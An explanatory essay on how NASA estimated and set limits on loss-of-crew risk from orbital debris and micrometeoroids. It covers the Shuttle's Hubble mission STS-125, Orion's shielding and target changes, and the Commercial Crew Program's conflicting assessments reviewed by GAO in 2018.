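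If the specialists found serious damage, a spacewalking astronaut could fill small cracks with a heat-resistant sealant or cover a hole 13 to 100 mm wide with a flexible plate. If the repair failed, the crew could wait on the station for another Shuttle.

Hyde and colleagues estimated that late inspection could remove as much as 50% of the critical debris risk on a typical mission. For the 2009 flight to the Hubble Space Telescope, NASA credited it with removing 37%. An inspection saves the crew only if the damage is on a surface that the boom covers, the damage occurs before the inspection, someone notices it, and the repair or rescue works. If each of these four conditions had a 78% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the inspection would remove only 37% of the risk.

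A later inspection catches more of the damage but leaves less time to study the images and attempt a repair. Inspection also helps little unless the crew has an alternative to returning in a damaged orbiter, and finding one was a particular problem on missions to Hubble.

### STS-125: the last flight to Hubble

NASA cancelled its final Hubble servicing mission after the Columbia accident, then reinstated it as STS-125. Hubble orbits at about 560 km, where satellite break-ups had added to the debris, while the station was then at about 350 km. Malik (2008), in *NASA: Space Debris a Higher Risk for Hubble Shuttle Flight*, reported an estimated debris risk of 1 in 185, compared with about 1 in 300 for a typical station flight. Atlantis would also have no station to shield it, and it could not reach the station from Hubble's orbit if seriously damaged.

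NASA therefore prepared a second Shuttle, Endeavour, as a rescue ship. It could have launched in as little as three days, according to the Associated Press' *Shuttle Atlantis blasts off on last Hubble mission* (2009). Endeavour's crew of four would have caught Atlantis with the robotic arm, and the seven stranded astronauts would have crossed along a tether in three spacewalks over two days. Controllers would then have steered the empty Atlantis into the Pacific, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shuttle's risky mission to repair Hubble*. The rescuers would have faced the usual dangers of a Shuttle flight, including a debris risk of 1 in 294, or 1 in 217 if they skipped their own inspection.

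The figure of 1 in 185 already assumed that most of these precautions would be available. According to a NASA presentation described in *STS-125* (Gebhardt, 2009), planners took off 6% for a manoeuvre to lower part of the orbit after the crew released Hubble, in addition to the 37% for late inspection. Without these two reductions, the risk would have been roughly 1 in 110.

A fault on Hubble then delayed the launch from October 2008 to May 2009. In the meantime, an American communications satellite collided with a defunct Russian one. NASA calculated that this and other recent break-ups had increased the background debris flux by 36%, which raised the mission's risk to 1 in 157. The risk rose by only 18%, perhaps because about half of it came from micrometeoroids, which satellite collisions do not affect.

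Planners made up the difference without modifying the orbiter. They moved the orbit change a day earlier, which cut the risk by 3%, and scheduled close-up daylight photographs of the leading-edge panels with the tightest damage limits, which cut it by another 14%. NASASpaceflight's *HST farewell ahead of Late Inspections* (2009) quotes a presentation that gives the purpose of the photographs as to "take credit" for the camera and so reduce the risk numbers. This credit was justified if the camera would have revealed damage that the other sensors missed and the crew could have acted on it.

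| Estimate for STS-125 | Debris risk |
|---|---|
| Plan for October 2008 | 1 in 185 |
| Same plan after the new break-ups | 1 in 157 |
| With the earlier orbit change and extra photographs | 1 in 185 |
| Revised estimate, late April 2009 | 1 in 221 |
| Latest estimate on launch day, 11 May | 1 in 229 |

The presentation gave the 1 in 185 estimate an error factor of 1.35. An error factor is normally the ratio of the 95th-percentile estimate to the median. If NASA used the term that way, the range was about 1 in 137 to 1 in 250, with the 1 in 200 limit well inside it. The factor covered uncertainty about the distribution, speed and density of the particles. It apparently did not cover uncertainty about how much damage the panels could survive or how reliably an inspection would find damage, so the real range was probably wider.

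By then the Shuttle program needed approval from more senior agency officials to accept a debris risk above 1 in 200, but exceeding that limit did not in itself ground the Shuttle. The agency review was set for 30 April, and Gebhardt expected it to approve the flight. John Shannon, the program manager, had told reporters in 2008 that he didn't "get too hung up on the numbers" and that the threshold existed to make sure people discussed the risk properly.

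Managers could also have met the limit by cutting days from the mission. Dropping the crew's day off would have brought the risk to 1 in 201, and dropping two of the five spacewalk days would have brought it to 1 in 208. Those two days of work on Hubble added about 6 in 10,000 to the risk of losing the crew.

Managers did not need to cut anything to get below the limit. Dean (2009), in *Space Debris Risk Refined for Hubble Repair Flight*, reported the new figure of 1 in 221 just before the agency review, and the deputy program manager, LeRoy Cain, called the risk acceptable. Officials attributed the improvement to flying tail first and to the lower orbit after Hubble's release. The April presentation had already counted the lower orbit, so flying tail first probably accounts for more of the difference. Managers had been ready to request a waiver to fly STS-125 at 1 in 185, but they did not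 need one because the estimate moved back within the limit before launch.

Those last revisions were smaller than the error factor. If the factor is read the same way, an estimate of 1 in 221 could have meant a risk from 1 in 164 to 1 in 298. Atlantis returned without any debris problems, but that was very likely at any of these values.

### The final estimate

NASA's estimate of the Shuttle's total risk changed little in the program's last years. NASA's 2009 report to Congress, *Impacts of Shuttle Extension*, put it at 1 in 77, with a 90% range from 1 in 45 to 1 in 130. The updated assessment by Hamlin and colleagues gave a mean of 1 in 85. By February 2011, a few months before the last flight, the estimate was 1 in 90, according to a newspaper report quoted in Pearlman's *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (2011).

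The closest detailed breakdown is for the 1 in 85 figure. Debris was the largest contributor, at 1 in 277 (31% of the total), followed by main engine failures at 13%. If the debris risk stayed the same while the total risk fell to 1 in 90, debris would have accounted for about a third of the total.

Orbital debris became the top-ranked risk mostly because the estimated risk from foam and other launch debris fell, from 1 in 250 in the 2006 version to 1 in 840 in the 2009 version. That drop came from less foam loss and from the same inspections, repairs and rescue plans. For orbital debris, those measures roughly offset the stricter damage criteria, and the estimated risk rose from 1 in 320 to 1 in 277.

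The Shuttle as a whole had become far safer. NASA analysts calculated in hindsight that each of its first nine flights had carried a 1 in 9 chance of disaster. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that most of the improvement came in steps after the Challenger and Columbia accidents, when the causes were obvious and NASA fixed them. That kind of progress had ended by 2010. *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2* (Boyer, 2010) attributes much of the remaining risk to the basic design and the environment, and describes significant design improvements as unlikely before the program ended.

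Perfect protection from debris would have improved the Shuttle's 2009 estimate of total risk only from 1 in 85 to about 1 in 123, because the Shuttle had so many other ways to fail. Its debris risk, after credit for inspection and rescue, was 1 in 277 for a mission of 11.4 days. That is nearly as high as the 1 in 270 that NASA later allowed a capsule for all hazards over 210 days.

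## Orion: a target lowered and a flight path changed

NASA began Orion to replace the Shuttle on flights to the space station and later to carry crews to the Moon. On a station flight the capsule would stay in orbit for up to 210 days, about eighteen times as long as a typical Shuttle mission. NASA still hoped to make Orion ten times safer than the Shuttle, with a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 1,000.

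### Where 1 in 1,000 came from

The goal goes back to NASA's 2005 Exploration Systems Architecture Study, which compared ways of returning astronauts to the Moon and chose the rockets and spacecraft for Constellation. Its chapter *Risk and Reliability* concluded that crewed flights to the station might be at least ten times safer than the Shuttle once the new spacecraft's main engine had matured. The study took the Shuttle's risk to be about 1 in 100.

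For a mature vehicle on a station mission, the analysts calculated a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 900. This figure combined the risks from launch (44% of the total), re-entry and landing (31%), the engine burns that adjust the orbit and bring the capsule home (23%), and docking (2%). Launch contributed only about 1 in 2,000 because the planned rocket was a simple design based on a Shuttle booster, and the analysts expected an escape system to save the crew in about three out of four launch failures. The model did not include the months between docking and departure.

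The figure was also for a vehicle that had already flown many times. The study estimated the risk of the first crewed flight at about 1 in 50, twice the Shuttle's, because some of the engine technology would be new. The risk would fall to a tenth of the Shuttle's by about the seventh flight, but only if cargo flights with the same service module revealed faults in the meantime. Without those cargo flights, the spacecraft would be only about three times as safe as the Shuttle after eleven station missions.

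The analysts wanted to find "differences that make a difference" between designs and did not claim to calculate exact values, so their estimates are weak support for an absolute target. The tenfold improvement also did not apply to lunar missions. The study put the loss-of-crew probability of its preferred lunar mission at 1 in 55.

Constellation nevertheless adopted 1 in 1,000 as its goal. According to the safety panel minutes that Bergin quotes, NASA thought at the time that the goal was possible, and it was consistent with a request from the Astronaut Office.

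### What the study assumed about debris

The 2005 study argued that the capsule would be exposed to debris for a relatively short time and already had a good deal of built-in protection, and that shielding requirements would keep the hazard too small to affect the overall risk.

This is inconsistent with the study's figures. For twelve six-month missions to the station, the study gives a total chance of 1 in 50 that an impact would do enough damage to destroy the vehicle. The requirement was better than 1 in 120. If the risk is the same on every mission, the chance of surviving one mission is the twelfth root of 0.98, or 0.99832, which makes the risk about 1 in 595 per mission. That is worse than 1 in 1,000 before adding anything for launch or re-entry. The 1 in 120 requirement works out at about 1 in 1,500 per mission.

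Adding these risks to the study's figure for a mature vehicle gives the following totals:

| What the total includes | Loss-of-crew probability |
|---|---|
| Launch, engine burns, docking and re-entry only | 1 in 900 |
| Plus six months of debris at the required level | 1 in 560 |
| Plus six months of debris at the calculated level | 1 in 360 |
| Plus 210 days of debris at the calculated level | 1 in 330 |

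The totals count every loss of the vehicle as a loss of the crew, which is too pessimistic because astronauts inside the station could survive damage to their docked capsule and wait for another. But the table shows that the goal left little room for debris risk, since even the first row falls slightly short of 1 in 1,000.

At the study's calculated rate, debris would have added only about 1 in 7,700 to the risk of a two-week visit, so leaving it out of the model would have mattered little.

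### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270

Justin Kerr, who managed the spacecraft office in the Commercial Crew Program, told the safety panel that NASA had replaced the 1 in 1,000 target with 1 in 270 because debris had made the original unachievable. The new target was three times as safe as the Shuttle at the end of its career. The panel was sceptical of the new figure, but NASA said it could do no better.

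The minutes summarise Kerr's briefing, in which he described events several years old. He probably gave it on 13 May 2015, the date of a meeting in NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* that fits Bergin's article. In *Maximizing safety*, Werner and Zak (2015) date the change to 2010 and add that NASA would have cancelled the program if the risk had exceeded 1 in 270. The government cancelled Constellation anyway, but NASA kept the number and applied it to the commercial capsules, so they would have to be as safe as Constellation would have been.

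Orion's separate debris requirements show the same conflict with the original goal. *Orion Spacecraft MMOD Protection Design and Assessment*, a 2010 paper by Bohl, Miller and colleagues on behalf of NASA and Orion's builder, Lockheed Martin, gives the limit on debris risk to the crew as 1 in 800 for a station mission. That limit, for debris alone, was looser than the original goal for all hazards combined.

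NASA later tightened the debris allowance to 1 in 1,200. Under the original goal, that would have left 1 in 6,000 for all other hazards combined, but the 2005 study had estimated the launch risk alone at three times that.

### Shielding Orion for the station

Orion has a cone-shaped crew module, which returns to Earth, and a cylindrical service module behind it, which carries the main engine, propellant tanks and radiators. The main heat shield covers the base of the cone. The tiled sides of the cone, called the backshell, stay cooler than the heat shield during re-entry but are much more exposed in orbit.

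The backshell contributed 86% of the debris risk, or 1 in 2,561, in Bohl and colleagues' breakdown of ten parts of the vehicle for an unspecified mission. The propellant tanks came next, at 1 in 42,827. The main heat shield contributed only 1 in 609,417, because the engineers had extended the wall of the service module forward to cover it.

The engineers used results like these to decide where to add protection and where to remove it:

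| Part of Orion | Protection |
|---|---|
| Backshell | Tiles and supporting panels thick enough to meet the debris requirement |
| Main heat shield | Extended service module wall, and thicker material at the exposed rim |
| Docking mechanism | An outer bumper, with layers of fabric behind it on station missions |
| Thruster pods and star trackers | Inner housings to keep out re-entry heat if the tiles are damaged |
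| Propellant tanks | Kevlar cloth over foam, in amounts that depended on the mission |
| Radiators | Coolant lines with thicker walls on the outward side |
| Service module walls | Fabric blankets, on station missions only |

The Kevlar on the tanks performed 2.5 times as well as a double aluminium wall of the same mass. The foam behind the Kevlar compresses, which gives the cloth room to stretch as it catches the fragments and spreads the force over a larger area of the tank.

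By 2010 the team had fired almost 150 test shots at Orion's materials. Analysts had earlier adapted existing ballistic limit equations to Orion's new combinations of materials, and the tests showed that these adaptations were "rough at best". Some equations overestimated a shield's performance and others underestimated it, so the errors partly cancelled out in the total. The remaining error mostly overstated the risk, because the analysts had chosen cautious inputs.

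Station missions also relied on a late inspection of the thermal protection, which the team chose as a way to improve safety with as little extra mass as possible. With all these measures, the calculated risks were:

| Mission | Longest duration | Risk of losing the crew to debris | Risk of losing the mission to debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 212 days | 1 in 1,208 | 1 in 160 |
| Short lunar visit | 22 days | 1 in 2,822 | 1 in 1,685 |
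| Lunar outpost | 225 days | 1 in 536 | 1 in 259 |

The risk to the crew on a station mission only just met the allowance of 1 in 1,200, and the risk to the mission exactly matched its limit of 1 in 160. The engineers had apparently stopped adding protection once they reached the required numbers, as a numeric limit encourages them to do when mass is tightly constrained.

The 1 in 1,208 risk is less than half the 2005 study's debris risk, which comes to about 1 in 520 over 210 days, but the difference can't all be credited to the shielding because the two calculations count different things. In the 2010 analysis, damage that made Orion unsafe for re-entry while it was docked counted as a lost mission and not as a lost crew, because the astronauts could stay on the station.

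Debris was less likely to end a lunar outpost mission than a station mission, because the environment around the Moon is milder. Yet the risk to the crew was more than twice as high, because a crew at the Moon had no space station to wait in. Some of the difference may also come from the fabric blankets that engineers left off for lunar flights.

The station figure therefore depended on someone finding the damage, and on the station being able to support a stranded crew until another spacecraft arrived. Impacts were about 7.5 times as likely to end the mission as to kill the crew. If the two categories do not overlap, only 1 in 36 of the mission-ending impacts would have had to be fatal for the risk of losing the crew to debris alone to reach 1 in 1,000, and nearly half for it to reach 1 in 270.

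The 2010 result also shows that debris, the usual explanation for the 1 in 270 limit, can't by itself account for it. A debris risk of 1 in 1,208 would take up only 22% of that limit and leave 1 in 348 for everything else. Debris can explain why NASA gave up on 1 in 1,000, but to go as far as 1 in 270, the agency must also have expected the rest of the mission to be much riskier than the 2005 study had predicted, or wanted a large margin.

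It would have needed some margin for debris. The 2010 analysis used ORDEM 2000, and ORDEM 3.0, which includes steel particles, might have given a worse result for the same capsule.

### Taking shielding off again

Under Artemis, NASA's current lunar program, Orion flies to the Moon instead of spending months docked at the space station. This exposes it to less debris, so NASA has removed some of its shielding to save mass.

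*Orion Meteoroid and Debris Analysis with a Single Kevlar Layer Enhancement* (Miller and Deighton, 2021) describes a reduction in the Kevlar around the propellant tanks of Orion's service module. Early designs had up to five layers in the insulation there. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), which supplies the service module, cut this to two layers for the second and third missions and planned to use one from Artemis IV onwards. One layer weighs 0.23 kg per square metre, or about 8 kg over the roughly 35 m² of the service module in the analysis. If the earlier cloth weighed about the same, going from five layers to one would save around 30 kg.

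Engineers tested the single layer by firing 52 shots at copies of five parts of the service module. They then recalculated the risk for a standard 14-day mission to a high lunar orbit. ESA counts any damage to a propellant tank as failure, while NASA accepts craters up to a fifth of the way through the thickest part of the tank wall, and only shallower ones where the wall is thinner.

| Definition of failure | Risk estimated before the tests | Risk estimated after the tests |
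|---|---|---|
| ESA: any damage | 1 in 1,288 | 1 in 3,152 |
| NASA: damage beyond an accepted depth | 1 in 7,437 | 1 in 17,507 |

The tests more than halved the estimated risk under both definitions, but both columns are for the same single-layer shield, so they do not show that one layer protects as well as two. Miller and Deighton treat the change to one layer as accepting some additional risk to save mass. The choice of definition had a larger effect than the tests did. After the tests, the estimated risk was still 5.6 times as high under ESA's definition as under NASA's.

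The overall risk fell, but a few individual risks rose. Under ESA's definition, the risk through the radiator panels increased from 1 in 13,257 to 1 in 10,312.

Two shots at the radiator panels show how much the debris material matters. An aluminium sphere 7 mm wide left a crater 0.08 mm deep in the 2 mm plate that represented the tank wall. A steel sphere half as wide, with little more than a third of the mass, left a crater 1.6 mm deep. Nearly all the shots were at about 7 km/s, but micrometeoroids arrive about three times as fast. Miller and Deighton call for more tests and simulations to check how well their equations work at other speeds.

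### Check the systems or leave early?

Going to the Moon also changed the overall risk NASA expected Orion's crews to face. Werner and Zak report that NASA put the loss-of-crew probability for a mission to an asteroid or Mars at 1 in 75. The estimate upset the safety panel because it meant such a flight would be riskier than one of the last Shuttle missions.

In its 2017 report, the NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel listed debris as a top risk for Orion's first two flights with its new rocket, even though a spacecraft bound for the Moon can leave the worst of the man-made debris behind within hours. NASA had to choose how long to keep Orion in low orbit. Staying there would let the crew check Orion's systems and return quickly in an emergency, but moving to a higher orbit or leaving for the Moon would reduce exposure to debris. The panel considered the checks especially important on the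 second flight, when Orion would first carry its full life-support system.

Orion's 2010 results give a rough idea of how much risk each day of checks might add. At the rate calculated for a station mission, the probability of debris killing the crew is about 1 in 250,000 per day. But that assumes the crew can shelter on the station. The probability of damage serious enough to end the mission was about 1 in 34,000 per day, and without a station more of this damage would be fatal. The risk on a lunar flight could be several times higher, because Orion would have less shielding and might pass through orbits with more debris.

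Suppose, pessimistically, that a day in low orbit carried a 1 in 5,000 debris risk. The checks would still be worthwhile if they had more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill the crew on the way to the Moon. New hardware can easily be that unreliable. The 2005 study, for example, assumed that Constellation's proposed methane engine had a 20% chance of failing on its first flight.

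This is a good argument for testing Orion near the Earth, but the tests don't have to be in low orbit. In a high orbit, the crew can still come home without going around the Moon and spend most of their time away from the debris. NASA planned the second flight, which it renamed Artemis II and flew in 2026, this way. After a short time in low orbit, the rocket's upper stage would put Orion into a long, elliptical orbit lasting about a day, and the crew would test the life-support system before committing to the trip to the Moon.

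The upper stage also has to survive the debris in low orbit, because a damaged stage might not be able to complete its burns. In 2017 NASA studied whether to put astronauts on the first flight and concluded that this was technically feasible but would put the crew at significantly greater risk. The heat shield had not yet had a full flight test, and the spacecraft for that flight had no life-support system. During the study, NASA also learned that the upper stage could tolerate impacts better than earlier assessments had suggested, which lowered the estimated risk of waiting in low orbit without adding any mass.

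The panel thought the program had balanced the two concerns reasonably well, and expected later missions to spend less time in low orbit as NASA gained experience with Orion. That will reduce the risk from man-made debris but not from micrometeoroids, which can hit Orion all the way to the Moon. In Miller and Deighton's analysis, the upper stage covers the rear of the service module until Orion has left for the Moon, so only micrometeoroids can hit its rear surfaces. Those surfaces account for 64% of the service module's calculated risk under ESA's definition of failure and 78% under NASA's.

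## Commercial crew: one target measured in several ways

NASA carried the 1 in 270 limit over from Constellation to the Commercial Crew Program "to keep an even playing field", according to the safety panel minutes that Bergin quotes. In September 2014 it included the limit in fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and up to $2.6 billion for SpaceX. By 2018, NASA officials planned to test the two companies' capsules against three limits, using two debris models.

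### How NASA divided the limit

In March 2015, six months after signing the contracts, NASA changed the loss-of-crew requirement to measure how well a capsule's design withstands debris. The new clause, in NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015), required a company to show that the mean loss-of-crew probability for a 210-day mission was no greater than 1 in 200. The company could not count help from the station, such as inspections of the capsule's thermal protection. NASA kept the wording in the 2017 edition, which describes the limit as a test of robust design that the company manages alone.

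The mission as a whole still had to meet 1 in 270. According to the minutes that Bergin quotes, NASA had divided that requirement between the companies and its own program, and had committed to closing the gap between 1 in 200 and 1 in 270 with operational mitigations. These reduce risk by changing a vehicle's operation rather than its design, for example by inspecting the capsule or shortening its stay.

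A probability of 1 in 200 is 0.50% and 1 in 270 is 0.37%, so the operational mitigations have to remove 26% of the total risk. But they act only on the risk in orbit, because a camera on the station can't make a rocket or a parachute safer. If a capsule uses its whole allowance of 1 in 500 (0.20%) for ascent and entry combined, this much is left for the time in orbit:

| Limit for the whole mission | Left for orbit |
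|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (0.50%), without help from the station | 0.30%, or 1 in 333 |
| 1 in 270 (0.37%), with operational mitigations | 0.17%, or 1 in 587 |

For a capsule that only just meets the company's limit, the mitigations therefore have to remove 43% of the risk in orbit, which is a lot to expect from inspections. NASA credited late inspection with removing 37% of the debris risk on the Shuttle's last flight to Hubble. If debris caused all the risk in orbit, the same percentage would lower the capsule's risk only from 1 in 200 to 1 in 257. Removing 50%, the most that NASA engineers thought inspection could achieve on a typical Shuttle mission, would lower it to 1 in 286. NASA could also close the gap by shortening the stay, but without inspections it would have to cut the stay from 210 days to about 119, and it needs the capsules to stay for about six months.

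The rules for checking the company's limit also determine which kinds of rescue count. Analysts cover the whole period from boarding until the crew leaves the capsule after landing, and they can take credit for the launch escape system. If a fault leaves the capsule unable to return, they assume that the chance of a successful rescue is 97% to 99% multiplied by the chance that a capsule re-enters safely. NASA chose this range because it had not finished planning such rescues.

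The rescue credit can reduce the risk from a known fault to about a fiftieth of its original value. It doesn't reduce the risk from an unnoticed hole in the heat shield, and the company can't count the station inspections that might reveal one. These rules help explain why hidden debris damage contributes so much to the company's figure.

### The limit on launch and re-entry

Ed Mango, who ran the Commercial Crew Program in 2011, described the limits on ascent and entry differently in an Air & Space Magazine interview excerpted by Boing Boing. He gave separate limits of 1 in 500 for ascent and 1 in 500 for entry, with 1 in 270 for the whole mission. NASA had separated the two phases so that a company could not use an excellent ascent to justify weaker protection during entry.

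Two risks of 1 in 500 add up to about 1 in 250, which is worse than 1 in 270 even without the risk from time in orbit. Mango's figures therefore make sense only as separate upper limits, because a capsule that reached both would exceed 1 in 270. By 2015 NASA had a single limit of 1 in 500 for the two phases combined, and it kept that limit in 2017. A figure of 1 in 1,000 for each phase would be the same limit split evenly.

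NASA does not require ascent and entry to have equal risk, so a capsule with an ascent risk of 1 in 2,000 could have an entry risk of up to 1 in 667. This allows some of the trading of risk between phases that Mango wanted to prevent, but the combined limit is still the stricter of the two versions, since neither phase can exceed 1 in 500 under it.

### Four assessments of the same capsules

For its 2018 audit, GAO asked NASA officials how they would assess the loss-of-crew probability of the two capsules. Their answers differed in the limit, the debris model, and whether they would count operational mitigations:

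| Who would make the assessment | Limit | Debris model | Operational mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's safety chief, for agency certification | 1 in 150 | Updated | Counted |
| Commercial Crew Program office | 1 in 270 | Former | Not counted |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | Updated for SpaceX, former for Boeing | Not counted |
| The program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | Updated | Not counted |

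The former model was ORDEM 2000 and the updated one was ORDEM 3.0. The chief safety officer's 1 in 200 came from a change the program made after signing the contracts. But the contracting officer still held each company to the full 1 in 270 without inspections, so the way NASA's requirements document divided the limit did not match that officer's reading of the contracts.

GAO doesn't explain why the two contracts used different debris models. NASA may have been reluctant to change a test it had already agreed to, since new requirements can raise the price of a fixed-price contract. By April 2018, requirement changes of all kinds had added about $191 million to Boeing's contract and $91 million to SpaceX's.

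A made-up capsule shows how much these choices matter. Suppose its combined risk for ascent and entry is 1 in 500, and debris is the only danger in orbit. The former model gives a debris risk of 1 in 600, the updated model gives 1 in 300, and inspections remove 40% of the debris risk.

| Assessment | Calculated risk | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification | 1 in 250 | 1 in 150 | Pass |
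| Program office | 1 in 273 | 1 in 270 | Pass |
| Contracting officer, if Boeing built it | 1 in 273 | 1 in 270 | Pass |
| Contracting officer, if SpaceX built it | 1 in 188 | 1 in 270 | Fail |
| The program's chief safety officer | 1 in 188 | 1 in 200 | Fail |

Every row describes the same capsule with the same actual risk. The 1 in 200 test is also harder for this capsule to pass than the program office's 1 in 270 test, although 1 in 270 looks stricter. If the risk from ascent and entry is 1 in 500, this is true whenever the updated model raises the debris risk by more than about 76%.

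In one of GAO's two examples, the program finds that neither company meets 1 in 270, but the agency finds that both meet 1 in 150 because it counts inspections. In the other, the program uses the former model and finds that Boeing meets 1 in 270, but the agency uses the updated model and finds that Boeing doesn't meet even 1 in 150.

For the second example to occur, the updated model would have to multiply the estimated debris risk by at least 2.7, assuming ascent and entry used their full allowance. The factor would be higher if inspections reduced the risk. GAO presented the example as a possibility and did not publish either company's results.

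The choice of model clearly mattered, though. Donald McErlean, a member of the safety panel, told a public meeting in May 2017 that the numbers "depend very heavily on the model of orbital debris", and that the models had been validated to some degree but were not perfect (Foust 2017, *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*).

The older model makes sense for deciding whether Boeing has fulfilled its contract, because a company that has designed a capsule to meet an agreed test can fairly object if the customer later makes the test harder. An official deciding whether to put astronauts on board should use the best current estimate of the danger, which favours the updated model. A pass under the contract should therefore not settle whether the capsule is safe enough to carry astronauts.

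GAO's main objection was that NASA had not decided how to reconcile the results. Federal standards require managers to define, in specific and measurable terms, how much risk they will tolerate, but at NASA the amount depended on who presented the analysis.

### The memo behind 1 in 150

The safety panel had foreseen this problem in 2009, shortly after NASA revised its rules for crewed spacecraft to rely less on prescribed backup systems and more on each program's own risk analysis. The panel welcomed the change but warned that programs might adopt inconsistent ideas of "safe enough", especially if outside companies built the vehicles. It recommended that NASA set acceptable risk levels for the whole agency. *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen, 2011), a presentation by NASA's safety office, gives this recommendation as part of the policy's origin.

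The resulting policy uses two risk levels for each type of mission, as Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*. The threshold is the highest risk NASA will tolerate in a new vehicle, and officials use it when deciding whether to acquire one. The goal is a lower risk that NASA considers acceptable for repeated missions over the long term. A vehicle whose risk falls between the two can fly, but its program has to keep making it safer until it reaches the goal.

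A May 2011 memo from NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance set the threshold for flights to the station at 1 in 150. Under the memo, a breach would start a termination review of the Commercial Crew Program. The review would not necessarily end the program, but it was a much heavier consequence than the waiver request NASA planned for missing 1 in 270.

The threshold allows 80% more risk than 1 in 270. A capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 200, for example, could miss the contract requirement and still be well below the threshold for a termination review. Agency officials told GAO that this was the first time NASA had used the loss-of-crew probability as a safety threshold.

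The 2011 policy left room for different calculations. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, NASA's instructions for station missions called for the mean probability and for methods like those it had used for the Shuttle, the station and Constellation. When ORDEM 3.0 came out in 2014, NASA had to choose between updating the calculation and keeping it consistent with the one it had in mind when it set the limit.

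Groen pointed out that a risk estimate also depends on how mature the vehicle is assumed to be, which GAO's comparison does not cover. Analysts can estimate the risk of a vehicle's first flight, of a vehicle already proven in operation, or of a mature design with only uncontrollable risks left. The results will differ, because early flights can expose mistaken assumptions and design faults. Past programs had assumed a mature vehicle. The choice would have mattered a great deal for the Shuttle, whose first flights were about ten times as risky as its last ones.

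### Design tool or numeric gate

The manager of the Commercial Crew Program preferred to treat the loss-of-crew probability as a design tool, but the May 2011 memo made it a threshold that a vehicle has to meet before a decision such as certification can go ahead.

There is good evidence that the requirement worked as a design tool. In 2017 both companies' figures were still "somewhat worse than those targets", according to panel minutes quoted in NASASpaceflight's *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* (2017), and the program was looking for design changes or workarounds. McErlean told the May meeting that the requirement had led both companies to make their vehicles considerably safer than they might otherwise have been. In November, SpaceNews reported that Lisa Colloredo, the program's deputy manager, thought the requirement had served its purpose of drawing attention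 to the largest risks.

These benefits probably depended on the number also being a requirement. McErlean described it as an incentive, and a company has less reason to pay for extra shielding if missing the target has no consequences. The incentive was not absolute, because McErlean expected NASA would probably have to issue a waiver, and Colloredo said the agency might accept a capsule that came close to 1 in 270.

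Bill Gerstenmaier, who led human spaceflight at NASA, warned that pursuing the number blindly could make a vehicle less safe. A backup system might improve the calculated figure but also make the vehicle more complex and introduce unforeseen failures. This concern applies less to debris shields, which have no moving parts, but the mass they add leaves less for the rest of the vehicle.

Gerstenmaier thought the figure was useful for comparing designs within the same model but misleading as an absolute measure of risk. He admitted he had no better method. The safety panel gave a similar warning in its report for 2017, although its earlier recommendation had led NASA to set agency-wide limits.

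Dezfuli and colleagues explain that the absolute figure is unreliable for a new vehicle because a probabilistic risk assessment adds up only the accidents that analysts have thought of, and analysts may badly underestimate some of those. Looking back at the Shuttle, NASA found that the risk from unknown and underestimated dangers had initially been at least three times the risk it understood.

If the same were true of a new capsule, a calculated risk of 1 in 270 would mean an actual risk of about 1 in 68. To meet the 1 in 150 threshold, the capsule would need a calculated risk no higher than 1 in 600. The Shuttle's ratio may not apply to a simpler vehicle with an escape system, but NASA's threshold was supposed to cover actual risk, including dangers missing from the analysis. The NASA paper therefore suggests subtracting a margin for those dangers from the threshold before setting a limit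 on calculated risk. The margin would shrink as the vehicle gained flight experience.

If the calculation misses other dangers, it also overstates debris's share of the risk. A debris risk of 0.17% makes up 46% of a total of 1 in 270. If the actual total were four times the calculated one, and none of the difference came from debris, its share would fall to about 12%. Debris may therefore rank first partly because analysts know to include it, while some faults in a new engine or parachute are still undiscovered. The possibility of such faults is a good reason to test the rest of the vehicle thoroughly, without neglecting debris, even when the model ranks debris first.

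NASA's rules already treat the number as only part of the evidence. According to Groen's presentation, calculated values are "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe". A vehicle also has to tolerate failures of its critical systems. The companies can count emergency equipment such as the launch escape system towards the loss-of-crew limit, but not towards failure tolerance.

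Dezfuli and colleagues also say a vehicle should be as safe as reasonably practicable. This means that even if the vehicle already meets its limit, its risk should be reduced until further improvement would require a disproportionate sacrifice in cost, schedule or performance. McErlean made a similar judgement about the two capsules, saying that the panel knew of no area where spending a little money would have made either considerably safer.

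So the number can serve as both a design tool and a gate. A gate can be useful without giving the true chance of death, as long as passing it is not the only condition for flight and everyone calculates the number in the same way. NASA's rules included other conditions for flight, but its 2018 assessments did not all calculate the number in the same way. Even the comparisons that Gerstenmaier thought worthwhile depend on using the same model.

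### NASA's reply and the recommendations

GAO recommended that the responsible NASA officials agree on how they would determine the agency's tolerance for loss-of-crew risk, and record this before certification. NASA partly agreed, replying that it had already documented its tolerance in the May 2011 memo and in its certification requirements. The Commercial Crew Program was responsible for ensuring that the companies met the 1 in 270 target, and would request a waiver if a capsule could not meet it.

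That procedure was close to what the safety panel had asked for. McErlean wanted any decision to accept a higher risk to be made formally, with a full account of the alternatives and consequences and a signature from the appropriate authorities. A waiver at least records who accepted the extra risk and why.

NASA conceded that several documents with different limits could be confusing, but its reply did little to clear this up. NASA gave the value in its certification requirements as 1 in 270, whereas the 2017 requirements document sets 1 in 200 for the company's system. GAO objected that NASA had still not settled which debris model to use or whether to count inspections. Until NASA settled both, it would be unclear whether a capsule needed a waiver.

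GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented. According to GAO's recommendations page, the program determined its risk tolerance for Boeing's system in August 2019 and for SpaceX's in March 2020, and documented that each company met the loss-of-crew requirement in its contract. The page does not give the calculated values, the debris models or any credit for inspections. If the contracts still specified different debris models, as they had in 2018, the two companies were assessed differently.

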